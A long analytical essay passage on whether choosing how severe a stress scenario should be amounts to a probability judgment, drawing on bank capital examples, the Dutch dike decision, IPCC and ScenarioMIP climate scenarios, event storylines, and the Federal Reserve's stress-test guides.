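Rankings across different kinds of event are more informative. Suppose the supervisor says that 15% unemployment is less likely than a great earthquake under the capital, which the banks don't have to prepare for either. If seismologists put the chance of the earthquake at 1 in 500 a year and the supervisor accepts their figure, then the supervisor must put the annual probability of 15% unemployment below 0.2%. A series of such comparisons can considerably narrow the range of probabilities someone could assign to 15% unemployment, without their having to state one.

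The chooser's belief may also be too vague to compare with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% a year and an expert puts the probability of the two-week payments outage between 0.1% and 3%. The expert can't honestly reject the scenario as too remote until more evidence or more confidence brings the top of the range below 1%.

A bound on a probability can also be sincere but nearly useless. If "too remote" means "less than 5% a year", it excludes events that happen more than once in twenty years, but it fits an event with a return period of 25 years as well as one with a return period of 25,000. The range tends to be widest when an adversary chooses the event or there is no record to consult, and climate researchers have long disputed whether their scenarios should have probabilities at all. A wide range weakens the conclusion that choosing a severity is a probability judgment, but doesn't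 refute it, because someone who says "less than 5%" has still made a claim about the world that could be wrong.

### Two supervisors who choose the same severity

Cost raises a more serious objection, because people who hold very different beliefs may still choose the same scenario, each for good reasons.

Suppose a supervisor must decide how large a capital buffer banks should hold, and the scenario's severity is the loss this buffer must cover. Each extra £1 of buffer costs 2p a year, perhaps because banks lend a little less. If losses exceed the buffer, each £1 of shortfall does £b of damage to depositors, borrowers and taxpayers.

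Consider the effect of adding one more pound to a buffer of size k. It costs 2p every year, whether or not there is a crisis. It saves £b, but only in a year when losses exceed k, which happens with probability p(k). On average it therefore saves b × p(k) a year, and it is worth adding as long as that is more than 2p. Larger losses are rarer, so p(k) falls as the buffer grows. The best buffer is the one at which the next pound would just pay for itself:

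p(k) = 0.02 / b

A shopkeeper deciding how many newspapers to order faces much the same problem, with unsold papers in place of idle capital and disappointed customers in place of a shortfall.

Suppose there are two supervisors, Hart and Lowe. Hart thinks that large losses are fairly common but that each pound of shortfall does only about 50p of harm, so b is 0.5 and the best buffer has an exceedance probability of 4%. Lowe thinks that large losses are rare but that a shortfall would set off a panic and do £2 of harm for each pound, so b is 2 and the best buffer has an exceedance probability of 1%. The table shows what each believes about losses of various sizes.

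| Loss the buffer must cover | Hart's annual exceedance probability | Lowe's annual exceedance probability | What £1 more buffer saves a year, according to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | 8% | 2% | 4p |
| £10 billion | 4% | 1% | 2p |
| £15 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 1p |
| £20 billion | 1% | 0.25% | 0.5p |

Hart and Lowe both choose £10 billion. Hart regards it as a 1-in-25-year loss and Lowe as a 1-in-100-year loss, but an observer who sees only the scenario can't tell which probability was used to choose it. Seeing their choices at other costs of capital wouldn't help, because both would reduce the severity to £5 billion if the cost doubled to 4p and raise it to £15 billion if the cost halved to 1p. Hart's probabilities are always four times Lowe's, and Hart's estimates of the damage are always a quarter of Lowe's, so multiplying probability by damage gives the same result for both.

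The observer can learn something about the supervisor's belief by learning about b from another source. If Lowe had published a study that put the damage at £2 for each pound, the observer could work backwards from the £10 billion to a belief of 1%. If the observer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 2, the belief lies between 1% and 4%. Both inferences depend on the assumption that the supervisor was minimising cost, rather than following tradition or bowing to pressure from the banks.

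### Inferring beliefs from choices

Economists have known for decades that choices alone do not reveal a person's probabilities. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives a short proof. In the standard theory of choice, a person judges an option by multiplying the probability of each state of the world by the value of what they would get in that state, then adding up the results. If we replace their probabilities with any others, none of them zero, and multiply the values in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, the two changes cancel out. Every total stays the same, and so does every choice. Even a complete record of what someone would choose in every situation is therefore compatible with any such set of probabilities, unless we know something about their values.

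Tsakas illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must believe he has a 10% chance of staying paralysed. But she might value money more if he recovers, because then they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, she must believe the chance that he stays paralysed is 25%.

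The standard solution is to assume that money has the same value in every state. For Hart and Lowe, this would mean assuming that they agree on how much harm a shortfall does. But supervisors can disagree about the harm as much as about the odds.

A person's choices can suggest the opposite of what they believe. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines asking a political expert who will win an election abroad. She believes that a certain candidate will win, but she detests him so much that money would mean nothing to her if he did. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and someone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she expected him to lose. Similarly, a bank executive who would lose his job in a severe crisis, however well the bank had prepared, has little reason to value capital that is useful only in such a crisis. He may then argue for a mild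 scenario even though he expects a severe one.

The Dutch dikes make it possible to test an inference of this kind, because the officials' probability is on record. Van Dantzig looked for the height that would minimise the cost of construction plus the expected losses from future floods. A textbook page, TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, gives the figures that the committee used for the province of South Holland:

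- Raising the dikes costs 40.1 million guilders a metre.
- A flood destroys property worth 24.2 billion guilders.
- Each extra 0.33 metres of height divides the annual exceedance probability by about 2.7.
- Future losses count for 1.5% less with each year of delay.

The rule differs a little from the one for bank capital, because once water comes over a dike the model treats everything behind it as lost, however small the excess. A slightly higher dike is worth its cost until the exceedance probability falls to

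p = (40.1 million × 0.33 × 0.015) / 24.2 billion

This comes to roughly 1 in 125,000 a year, and the dike should be 5.83 metres high. But after political discussions, the Dutch chose a design water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded. On the same curve, that level is about 5.0 metres.

Now suppose an economist knows the 5.0 metres, the building costs and the damage, but not the official probability. If she assumes that the government minimised its costs, she will conclude that it put the chance of higher water at 1 in 125,000 a year. The government's own figure was about twelve times as high. If instead she knows the probability but not the damage, she will conclude that the government valued the property at 2 billion guilders, when the committee's figure was 24.2 billion. Both inferences are badly wrong. Part of the gap may reflect an expectation that the dikes would usually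 survive water somewhat above the design level. (Later studies found that most of them were in fact likelier to fail than the design figure suggested, because of weaknesses in the ground.)

The calculation also depended on value judgments. Van Dantzig found no satisfactory way to price human life. He proposed multiplying the value of the property by a factor to allow for deaths and disruption, and thought that the responsible authorities should choose the factor. With South Holland's figures, doubling the damage halves the best exceedance probability and adds 23 centimetres to the dike, even though the estimated probabilities of different sea levels stay the same. Cautious assumptions also add height. Van Dantzig arrived at 6.73 metres by using the worst reasonable value for every uncertain quantity, whereas several less extreme combinations gave about 6 metres. He acknowledged that part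 of the final decision "hides itself behind the selection of these constants".

### What the stated reason adds

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists can't rely on choices alone to learn what people believe. He recommends asking people for their probabilities directly, and letting them answer with a range if they are unsure. One of his examples is a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $100, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, who were either selfish or fair-minded and held one of three beliefs about how likely various offers are to succeed. Four of the six offer exactly $50, including selfish proposers who fear that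 the other player will refuse a low offer, so an even split doesn't by itself show that the proposer cares about fairness.

Tsakas has an ingenious alternative that still relies on bets. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so her bets on which it was reflect only her beliefs. Say they show that she would put the chance that he took the drug at 60% if he recovered and 20% if he didn't. Her overall probability of recovery must then be 75%, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, the chance that he was given the drug. It is hard to think of an equivalent experiment for a committee of bank supervisors, and much easier to ask them why they stopped at the severity they chose.

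Suppose someone asks Hart and Lowe why they didn't test a loss of £15 billion. Hart answers, "It could well happen, but covering it would cost more than it's worth." Lowe answers, "It isn't plausible." Hart's reason is about cost, and an observer would still have to ask for Hart's probability. Lowe is claiming something about how often such losses occur. If they occurred once in 50 years on average, Hart would be right and Lowe, who puts them at once in 200 years, would be wrong.

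Lowe's claim is incomplete because it doesn't specify how improbable an event must be to count as implausible. Lowe would set the threshold at 1% a year, a choice that rests partly on a value judgment about how much harm a shortfall does. But whatever Lowe's reasons for choosing 1%, the statement that losses of £15 billion have a probability below 1% a year is about losses, and evidence can count for or against it.

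The phrase "too remote" is more ambiguous than "implausible", since it can mean "too remote to be worth the money". Hart could honestly call the £15 billion loss too remote while giving it a 2% chance. A listener who heard both supervisors use the phrase would learn only that each puts the loss below their own threshold, and these thresholds differ by a factor of four. The listener would need to hear their numbers to know that they disagree.

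An official may call a scenario implausible because it would be embarrassing to say that the banks would fail it. The statement is then poor evidence of what the official believes, but it is still a claim about probability, and others can ask the official to defend it.

The argument therefore holds only when the chooser justifies the severity by its plausibility. The choice then implies a bound on how likely the chooser thinks such a scenario is, but not a known frequency. A critic who tells a supervisor that the 8.5% scenario is "really" a 1-in-100-year event needs further evidence, either about recessions or about the supervisor's beliefs. A supervisor who rejects 15% unemployment as implausible, meaning unlikely, can't consistently deny having any view of its probability, but one who rejects it because preparing for it would cost too much can.

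## Climate scenarios published without probabilities

Climate researchers have been publishing scenarios without probabilities, and arguing about it, for a quarter of a century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Its *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contains 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six teams of modellers built them from four storylines about how societies, economies and technology might develop, and other researchers then fed the emissions into climate models to estimate future warming. The IPCC described all 40 as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence" and said that none was a best guess.

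In one group of scenarios, A1FI, the world keeps relying on fossil fuels, while in another, A1T, it mostly gives them up. In 2001 the IPCC estimated that the planet would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100, depending on the scenario and the climate model. A town choosing the height of a sea wall would want to know how likely warming of 5.8 °C was.

### Schneider's objection

The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* in 2001 that the IPCC had left users to decide for themselves how likely each scenario was. In the IPCC's (2007) summary of this objection, decision-makers will inevitably assign probabilities if experts don't, and will do so without the established techniques for controlling biases in such judgments.

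Schneider showed how much depends on the weights people assume when scenarios are published without probabilities. He combined emissions scenarios with estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and found that how often the combinations passed 3.5 °C of warming depended on which scenarios and estimates he included. In a later comparison, warming under A1FI emissions passed 3.5 °C before 2100 with either a medium or a high estimate of the climate's response, and exceeded it by much more than warming under A1T emissions did.

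As a made-up example, suppose the chance of passing 3.5 °C is 60% if the world follows A1FI and 10% if it follows A1T, and that these are the only two paths. Someone who gives the two equal weight gets 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%. Someone who gives A1FI one chance in five gets 20%, and someone who gives it four chances in five gets 50%. All three could accept everything in the same IPCC report.

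In July 2001, two climatologists did what Schneider had predicted. They wanted to estimate the odds of different amounts of warming, noted that the IPCC had given no likelihoods, and therefore assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. This made the result depend on how many scenarios of each kind the modellers happened to write, even though equal weights look neutral. If the six teams had written ten more coal-heavy scenarios, the calculated odds of high warming would have risen without any new evidence about coal.

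### Choices that nobody can count

Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped produce the scenarios, replied to Schneider that summer in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". In the natural sciences, they argued, probabilities come from repeated measurements. Emissions depend on social choices, such as whether governments tax carbon, and nobody can rerun the 21st century to count how often they do.

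This is true, but Schneider was asking for experts' degrees of belief, which don't depend on such a count.

A better argument for omitting probabilities is that emissions depend partly on how people react to the scenarios. If a government reads that high emissions are 80% likely, it may act to prevent them, which would make the published estimate wrong. But experts can avoid most of this problem by stating a conditional probability, such as the chance of high emissions if governments adopt no further climate policies, because that figure doesn't depend on whether governments do adopt them.

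The IPCC also recorded an objection based on "deep uncertainty", which exists when experts don't know, or can't agree on, which models and parameter values to use. A probability that experts supply under such conditions, such as 20%, may look well founded when it is closer to a guess. This seems to me the best reason for refusing to publish a single number, though it doesn't rule out publishing a wide range.

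In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, made a different criticism of the scenarios. They thought that a few detailed storylines were more likely to narrow people's view of the future than to broaden it, as scenario writers usually hope to do. Detail makes a story seem more probable, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters had shown, and it also makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan attributes the uncertainty in future emissions to changes in economic and geopolitical conditions, the pace of development in poorer countries, the uses of energy, and the technology and its costs, among other things. Four storylines can include only a few combinations of these. A reader who has studied the storylines closely may feel well informed about the whole range and so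 be overconfident.

If scenarios are published without probabilities, users may invent poor ones or forget that outcomes outside the published set are possible. Users of the best-known climate scenario have made both mistakes.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate researchers adopted four new pathways for greenhouse gases, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Radiative forcing is roughly the extra energy that the earth's surface and lower atmosphere gain compared with pre-industrial times. RCP8.5 was the highest, and its designers placed it towards the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy.

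RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four that assumed no climate policy, so it was the natural choice for researchers who wanted to compare a world that cut its emissions with one that didn't. Modellers also liked it because such strong warming is easy to tell apart from natural variations in climate. Many researchers labelled it "business as usual", which readers took to mean the future that current trends were leading to. Since nobody had attached a probability to RCP8.5, there was no official figure to contradict the label.

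Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. That worst case, RCP8.5, required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, but coal use had been roughly flat since 2013. Hausfather and Peters also wanted scenario developers to say how likely each pathway was.

Some replies disputed the facts. Later in 2020, Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues pointed out that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to those in RCP8.5. However, the four pathways hardly differ in their first fifteen years, so emissions over that period are almost no evidence of which one the world will follow to 2100.

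Others objected to the request for probabilities, including Judy Lawrence and two co-authors in a letter to *Nature* on assessing climate risk, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020). Planners who share this view look for decisions that would work tolerably well across a wide range of futures, so they can use extreme scenarios even if those scenarios are unlikely. For example, a port authority might test a new quay against half a metre, one metre and two metres of sea-level rise, and find that slightly deeper foundations would let it raise the quay later in all three cases. It would not need probabilities to learn this. But it would have had to decide not to test five metres, and if the two-metre case had required a far more expensive quay, it would have wanted to know how likely a two-metre rise was.

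At least one team has tried to estimate the missing probabilities. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions that climate models associate with each pathway to five sets of probabilistic projections from four economic models. It suggests that SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely in the second half of the century.

### Dropping a scenario as implausible

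ScenarioMIP is the international project that designs emissions scenarios for the world's main climate models. In April 2024, it proposed a new set that had to cover a range of "plausible" emissions (ScenarioMIP, 2024). The proposal defined "plausible" as "not impossible" for technical or geophysical reasons, or for other reasons that would put a scenario outside the range useful for exploring climate policy. It noted that critics had questioned the plausibility of SSP5-8.5, without commenting further.

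Two years later, the designers had changed both their definition of "plausible" and their judgment of SSP5-8.5. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". It calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The highest of the seven new scenarios, called High, is meant to be "as high as plausible".

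Is dropping SSP5-8.5 a probability judgment? By the designers' own definition it is. Their reasons also point that way. Cheap solar panels don't make a coal-powered century physically impossible, and the old story is no less coherent than it was in 2011. What they do is make it less likely that anyone will want to burn that much coal. Like the supervisor who accepts 8.5% unemployment and rejects 15%, they have committed themselves to exceedance probabilities on either side of a threshold t:

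p(SSP5-8.5) < t ≤ p(High)

They don't give a value for t. They call a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the purposes of the exercise. Choosing t is therefore partly a judgment about what the scenarios are for, and someone with another purpose could reasonably choose a different value. For example, an engineer responsible for a coastal nuclear waste store might care about futures that a tax official could ignore.

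The designers could have justified dropping SSP5-8.5 without judging its probability. They could have said that climate models take so much computing time that each scenario in the set displaces another. Or they could have said that the 2024 proposal left idealised and counterfactual pathways to other research projects, where physicists can still use one to study very strong warming.

Some old scenarios at the bottom of the range assumed emissions for the 2020s that the world has already exceeded. Anyone can reject these by checking the emissions record, but rejecting the top scenario requires a judgment about the next 75 years.

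Van Vuuren and colleagues are open about most of this. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and acknowledge that the future might fall outside their range. They expect people to consider the High scenario less likely than the middle ones. They decline to give probabilities because the available methods require choices that researchers do not widely agree on, and they leave the question to later work. This is reasonable, but they still make probability judgments when they rank the scenarios and set a lower bound on the likelihood of each.

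None of the seven scenarios includes damage from climate change itself, such as failed harvests or slower economic growth. This is mainly because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate that damage, and would count it twice if it were already included. The designers therefore judge High to be plausible only on the assumption that warming does not harm the economy. The assumption matters most for High, where the warming is greatest. In reality, the damage might well reduce economic activity and emissions, in which case p(High) would be lower than the judgment suggests.

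### Disagreement about the new top scenario

The High scenario has already drawn the same complaint as its predecessor. In the open review of *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque said the set still contained something close to RCP8.5, and asked whether the critiques had been "unfounded and/or ignored". The designers answered that they had set the upper end of emissions as high as they could and still ended up below 7 W/m².

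Some critics consider that too high. *The apocalypse machine rolls on* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, looks at an older scenario that reaches 7 W/m². In it, the world's population approaches 13 billion by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. The article treats neither as remotely plausible and suggests that even 6 W/m² may be too high.

The criticism is weaker than it sounds because it mostly concerns one story about how the world could reach 7 W/m². Van Vuuren and colleagues found that quite different societies could produce similarly high emissions, including a rich, fast-growing world and one of hostile regional blocs. As Morgan and Keith argued, people who know one detailed route to an outcome tend to judge the outcome by that route. But every route needs fuel, and total fossil fuel use in High is considerably larger than the known reserves that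 companies could extract at today's prices. It's possible only if higher prices or better technology open up other deposits.

Neither side has said how unlikely a scenario must be before it stops being plausible, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the odds of reaching 7 W/m² or only about what odds are worth modelling. If the designers and a critic both put the chance at 3%, but the designers' threshold is 1% and the critic's is 5%, no evidence about coal could settle their dispute.

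Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that President Trump responded to the scenario's retirement by announcing that a United Nations climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The designers had said that SSP5-8.5 had *become* implausible, so it could still have been a sensible scenario in 2011. A forecaster who lowers the chance of rain from 10% in the morning to 1% by noon hasn't admitted an error. But the scenario's designers never published an initial probability, and people who had heard RCP8.5 described as business as usual had some excuse for thinking it was a forecast.

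Retiring the scenario also does not rule out the warming that people associate with it. The designers expect the new set to produce warming of between about 1.5 and almost 3.5 °C by 2100, compared with the late 19th century. But these are central estimates, and the climate may respond more strongly than the models' average. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, published by a consortium of the modellers who produce emissions scenarios, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. A city that prepares for heat should consider the probability of 4 °C from all causes, of which emissions as high as in SSP5-8.5 are only one.

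### Storylines that start from an event

The most developed modern defence of working without probabilities concerns weather rather than emissions. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, define a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past events or plausible future ones. They do not assess its prior probability, but take an event as given and ask what drives it and how it would unfold in a warmer climate.

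Their main example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front arrived on 8 October, and two days of northerly winds piled up snow. On 10 October a warm front followed with a long, narrow band of very moist air. The snow melted under heavy rain, and floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Because of the shape of the mountains, some slopes received more than three times as much rain or snow as others nearby. Weather models had failed to forecast the event. Afterwards, the authorities built a dyke to protect the tunnel.

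A planner can turn this into a storyline about the future by keeping the same winds and raising the temperature. The advantage is easiest to see if we split the probability of such a flood in two:

P(flood) = P(weather pattern) × P(flood given the pattern)

Climate science is much better at estimating the second factor. Air holds about 7% more moisture for each 1 °C of warming, so the same winds in a climate 2 °C warmer would carry roughly 14% more water towards the mountains. Theory, observations and models largely agree on effects of this kind. But climate models disagree about how atmospheric circulation will change, and so about how often the winds will blow that way. A conventional forecast combines the two factors, and the uncertainty in the first can obscure what is known about the second. Shepherd and colleagues keep the reliable part separate by conditioning on the weather pattern.

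I think this is a real achievement, and it avoids the trouble with RCP8.5, because a statement that begins "if this storm came again in a warmer climate" is hard to mistake for a forecast. Anyone who has a probability for the weather pattern can still add it later.

Storylines can persuade people, too. A 1995 report for state and local government showed that a hurricane could flood New York's transport system, and later studies simulated how specific imaginary storms would flood the subway. This work led to little spending on flood defences, but when Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, the transit authority knew which tunnels were likely to flood and removed the electrical signal equipment from them. Most of the subway was running again within about a week, instead of the month it might otherwise have taken.

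Someone still has to choose the event for a storyline, and that choice reintroduces the probability judgment that storylines set aside. In a study of water supplies from the Upper Colorado River, researchers and water managers chose storylines from within the range of existing climate models, not at its edge or beyond. This limited severity by excluding the worst futures in the models and any that the models had missed. The researchers may have had good reasons for the limit, but they called the remaining storylines "plausible". Other storyline work looks for outcomes beyond what the models produce, because the models are known to leave out some processes. The two approaches could give a water manager very different worst cases, and physical consistency alone doesn't settle which to prepare for.

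Switzerland's civil protection office writes three storylines of increasing severity for each type of disaster. Shepherd and colleagues mention that planners can rate such storylines with statements like "worldwide at least one similar event occurred before". Such ratings base plausibility on precedent, which is only a rough guide to frequency.

Sillmann, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Event-Based Storylines to Address Climate Risk*, compare the approach to stress tests in emergency planning and recommend "putting emphasis on plausibility rather than probability". That works well for deciding which signals to remove from a tunnel when a hurricane is already on its way and a day from arriving. It also works for plans that people can revise, because a planner who can add to a dike in twenty years has less need to know the odds today. When new research suggested that the sea could rise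 further than the Dutch had assumed, their Delta Programme commissioned a study of the consequences. Its strategy allows for changing the defences as evidence arrives.

Other decisions are harder to revise. In 2009, New York opened a new subway station at South Ferry, on the southern tip of Manhattan, at a cost of about $550 million. It had no substantial flood protection, although the 1995 report had identified the old station next to it as high-risk. Sandy flooded the new station, and repairs lasted until 2017 and cost a similar amount. If a flood like that has a 1% chance of happening each year, repairs cost an average of about $5.5 million a year. At 0.1%, the average is about $550,000. The builders could learn from the imaginary storms in the earlier studies how water would get in, but they also needed to know roughly how often to expect a flood before they could decide how much to spend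 on protection.

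## How bank supervisors decide how bad is bad enough

Bank supervisors face a version of the South Ferry problem every year. The losses in their scenario help determine how much capital each bank must hold, so the supervisors have to choose one level of severity, and the banks have a financial reason to argue for a milder one.

Before the 2008 crisis, banks mostly chose how severe their own stress tests were. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for regulating banks, reviewed their record in *Principles for Sound Stress Testing Practices and Supervision* (2009). It found that the tests generally assumed mild, short-lived shocks. Even scenarios that banks called severe typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings. Boards and senior managers often regarded extreme or unusual scenarios as implausible.

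The crisis doesn't prove that these managers had the odds wrong. A manager who gave it a 1% chance in 2006 could have been right, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But it is hard to defend the view that losing more than three months' earnings was too remote to test, because housing slumps had helped cause regional banking crises in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s.

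### The Federal Reserve's guides

The Federal Reserve now ties severity to published rules, which it calls guides. It starts from the "recession approach", under which the scenario should resemble American recessions since the Second World War, particularly the severe ones. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve's proposal to revise the test, explains the existing guides for unemployment and house prices and proposes new ones for shares, commercial property and several other variables.

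Unemployment comes first, because the Federal Reserve considers it the best single indicator of a bad economy. It rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or to 10%, whichever is higher:

peak = the larger of (starting rate + 3 to 5 points) and 10%

If unemployment starts at 8%, it rises to between 11% and 13% in the scenario. If it starts at 4.5%, as in the 2026 test, even a 5-point rise would leave it below 10%, so the 10% floor applies and the rise is 5.5 points. Most of the increase comes early, which gives banks less time to adapt. On the proposed path, a 5.5-point rise over seven quarters would add about 1.5 points in the first quarter alone.

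The guide needs both parts because each would work badly alone. A scenario that always took unemployment to 10% would test very little if unemployment was already 9.5%. One that always added 4 points would be mildest in a boom, when banks tend to take more risks, and harshest in a slump, when they are already cutting lending. Regulators call such a test procyclical because it exaggerates the economy's swings. The choice between 3 and 5 points therefore depends partly on the stage of the economic cycle.

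In the Federal Reserve's stress scenarios, the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person falls by at least 25%, or to its early 2012 low if that is a bigger drop. The 25% is the average fall in three national housing slumps since 1980. The ratio fell by more than 40% in the last of these, so the other two falls must have averaged less than 18%. The prescribed fall is therefore harsher than the typical slump but milder than the worst one, unless prices start high enough for the 2012 low to apply.

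Under the proposed guide, commercial property prices fall by 30% to 45%, a range that the Federal Reserve describes as centred on the 39% fall of 2007–09. The Fed also justifies the two ends by the size of recent booms, which a later slump might undo. The median four-year rise between 2013 and 2024 was about 30%, and one four-year rise reached 43%. But a 43% rise takes prices from 100 to 143, and a fall of only 30% returns them to 100. Undoing a 30% rise takes a 23% fall. By this reasoning, the larger boom supports the bottom of the range rather than the top. The top has better support from the 39% fall in 2007–09 and from falls of more than 39% in some kinds of commercial property since the pandemic.

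In the scenario, shares fall by 50% if their price did not change over the previous year. The fall is larger by half of any gain that year, or smaller by half of any loss, up to a limit of 10 percentage points either way. If shares had risen by 16%, for example, they would fall by 58% in the scenario. The largest falls in the recessions that the Federal Reserve examined were 48% in 2007–09 and 46% in both 1973 and 2001.

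| Variable | Guide | Historical comparison | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 3 to 5 points, or to 10% if that is higher | Up 3 to 5 points in severe recessions of the last half-century, except COVID-19 | Up 5.5 points, to 10% |
| House prices | Ratio to income down 25%, or to its 2012 low if that is a bigger fall | Ratio down 25% on average in three slumps | Prices down 30% |
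| Commercial property prices | Down 30% to 45% | Down 39% in 2007–09 | Down 40%, as first proposed |
| Share prices | Down 40% to 60% | Down 46% to 48% in three recessions | Down 58% |

The Federal Reserve also considered a range of 35% to 65% for the fall in share prices. It objected that a 35% fall might be too mild to be credible, and that a 65% fall had not occurred in the United States since the war. But a 60% fall, which it allowed, had not occurred either, so precedent can't explain why the range stops at 60%.

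The proposal gives a more general reason for not widening the ranges, which is that their upper ends already reflect "the most severe plausible realizations" of each variable. If "plausible" means likely enough, as it usually does when someone is choosing between severities, then the Federal Reserve has accepted the inequality from the five-step argument:

p(65% fall) < t ≤ p(60% fall)

The proposal doesn't give a value for p, the exceedance probability, or t, the threshold for being plausible. It also gives reasons for narrow ranges that are unrelated to likelihood, mainly that they make the test more predictable for banks.

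### How often is a "severe post-war recession"?

The recession approach implies a frequency that anyone can estimate, even though it sounds like a description of history. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures, which begin in January 1948, unemployment reached 10% in three episodes by the end of 2025, peaking at 10.8% in late 1982, 10.0% in October 2009 and 14.8% in April 2020. Three episodes in 78 years is about 3.8% a year, or a return period of 26 years.

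The 2026 scenario can equally be described as a 5.5-point rise in unemployment over seven quarters. That has happened only once, in 2020, which suggests a return period of 78 years. In 1982 unemployment reached 10.8% mainly because it was already above 7% when the recession began. It rose by 5.6 points from its low in 2007 to its peak in 2009, but this took well over two years, and it did not rise by much more than 5 points in any seven quarters of that period.

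| What counts as "at least as bad" | Episodes, 1948–2025 | Average annual frequency | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 10% in any month | 3 (1982, 2009, 2020) | 3.8% | 26 years |
| Unemployment averages 10% over a quarter | 2 (1982, 2020) | 2.6% | 39 years |
| Unemployment rises 5.5 points, however slowly | 2 (2007–09, 2020) | 2.6% | 39 years |
| Unemployment rises 5.5 points within seven quarters | 1 (2020) | 1.3% | 78 years |

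The second row matters because the Federal Reserve uses quarterly averages in its scenarios. The average for the last quarter of 2009 was 9.9%, so by the Fed's measure the worst financial crisis since the 1930s fell just short of the 10% floor.

With unemployment starting at 4.5% in 2026, a rise of 5.5 points and a level of 10% are the same event. How often unemployment has risen that much is a better guide to the odds than how often it has reached 10%, because in 1982 it reached 10% from a high starting point. However, a bank's losses may depend on the level as well as the change. People who defend the scenario as ordinary will naturally cite the level, while those who attack it as extreme will cite the rise, using the same official series.

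The treatment of the pandemic matters even more. The Federal Reserve excludes COVID-19 when it says that unemployment rose by 3 to 5 percentage points in severe recessions. Without 2020, the number of 5.5-point rises within seven quarters falls to zero. Such a rise is still possible, but the 2026 scenario has a precedent only if one looks at the level of unemployment or counts a recession that the Federal Reserve treats as an exception.

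None of the counts gives a precise probability. If episodes arrive at random and conditions haven't changed, three in 78 years is compatible with an annual probability of about 0.8% to 11% at the 95% confidence level, and one in 78 years with about 0.03% to 7%. These ranges overlap too much to show whether the scenario is a 1-in-26-year or a 1-in-78-year event. The data do make it hard to maintain that it is a 1-in-1,000-year event, at least if 2020 is counted.

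Using only post-war recessions is also a choice. A record starting in 1929 would include the Great Depression, when unemployment reached about 25%. This would barely change the frequency of 10% unemployment, from three episodes in 78 years to four in 97, but it would matter a great deal for 15%. Unemployment has not reached 15% at any time since 1948, though it came very close in 2020. The longer record includes one such episode, which lasted for years, giving a frequency of about 1% a year. An American supervisor who rejects 15% as too remote is assuming that the 1930s are no longer a guide to the future. That may be right, given deposit insurance and many other changes, but it is a judgment about probability, and a supervisor who simply refers to "post-war recessions" makes it without defending it.

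### Why the Federal Reserve doesn't state a probability

The Federal Reserve considered a probabilistic approach, which would have started from a large economic model's forecast and then looked for a scenario with a chosen probability, such as the worst 5% or 1% of outcomes. It rejected this approach for several reasons. The recession approach guarantees a recession of a specified severity and is easier to explain. People tend to think about a bad economy in terms of how high unemployment goes, so they find it hard to choose between a 5% and a 1% outcome. Estimates of uncertainty around a forecast also depend on the model.

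The last point is a good one, because two respectable models could put the worst 1% of outcomes at 9% and 12% unemployment, and a supervisor who relied on either would give that model's assumptions a lot of influence over bank capital. The difficulty of choosing between 5% and 1% is less persuasive, because a supervisor who chooses 10% unemployment instead has still chosen how rare a recession to prepare for, but doesn't know how rare it is. The Federal Reserve could design the scenario from past recessions and then publish a rough range for its odds, and researchers have produced statistical scores for such scenarios.

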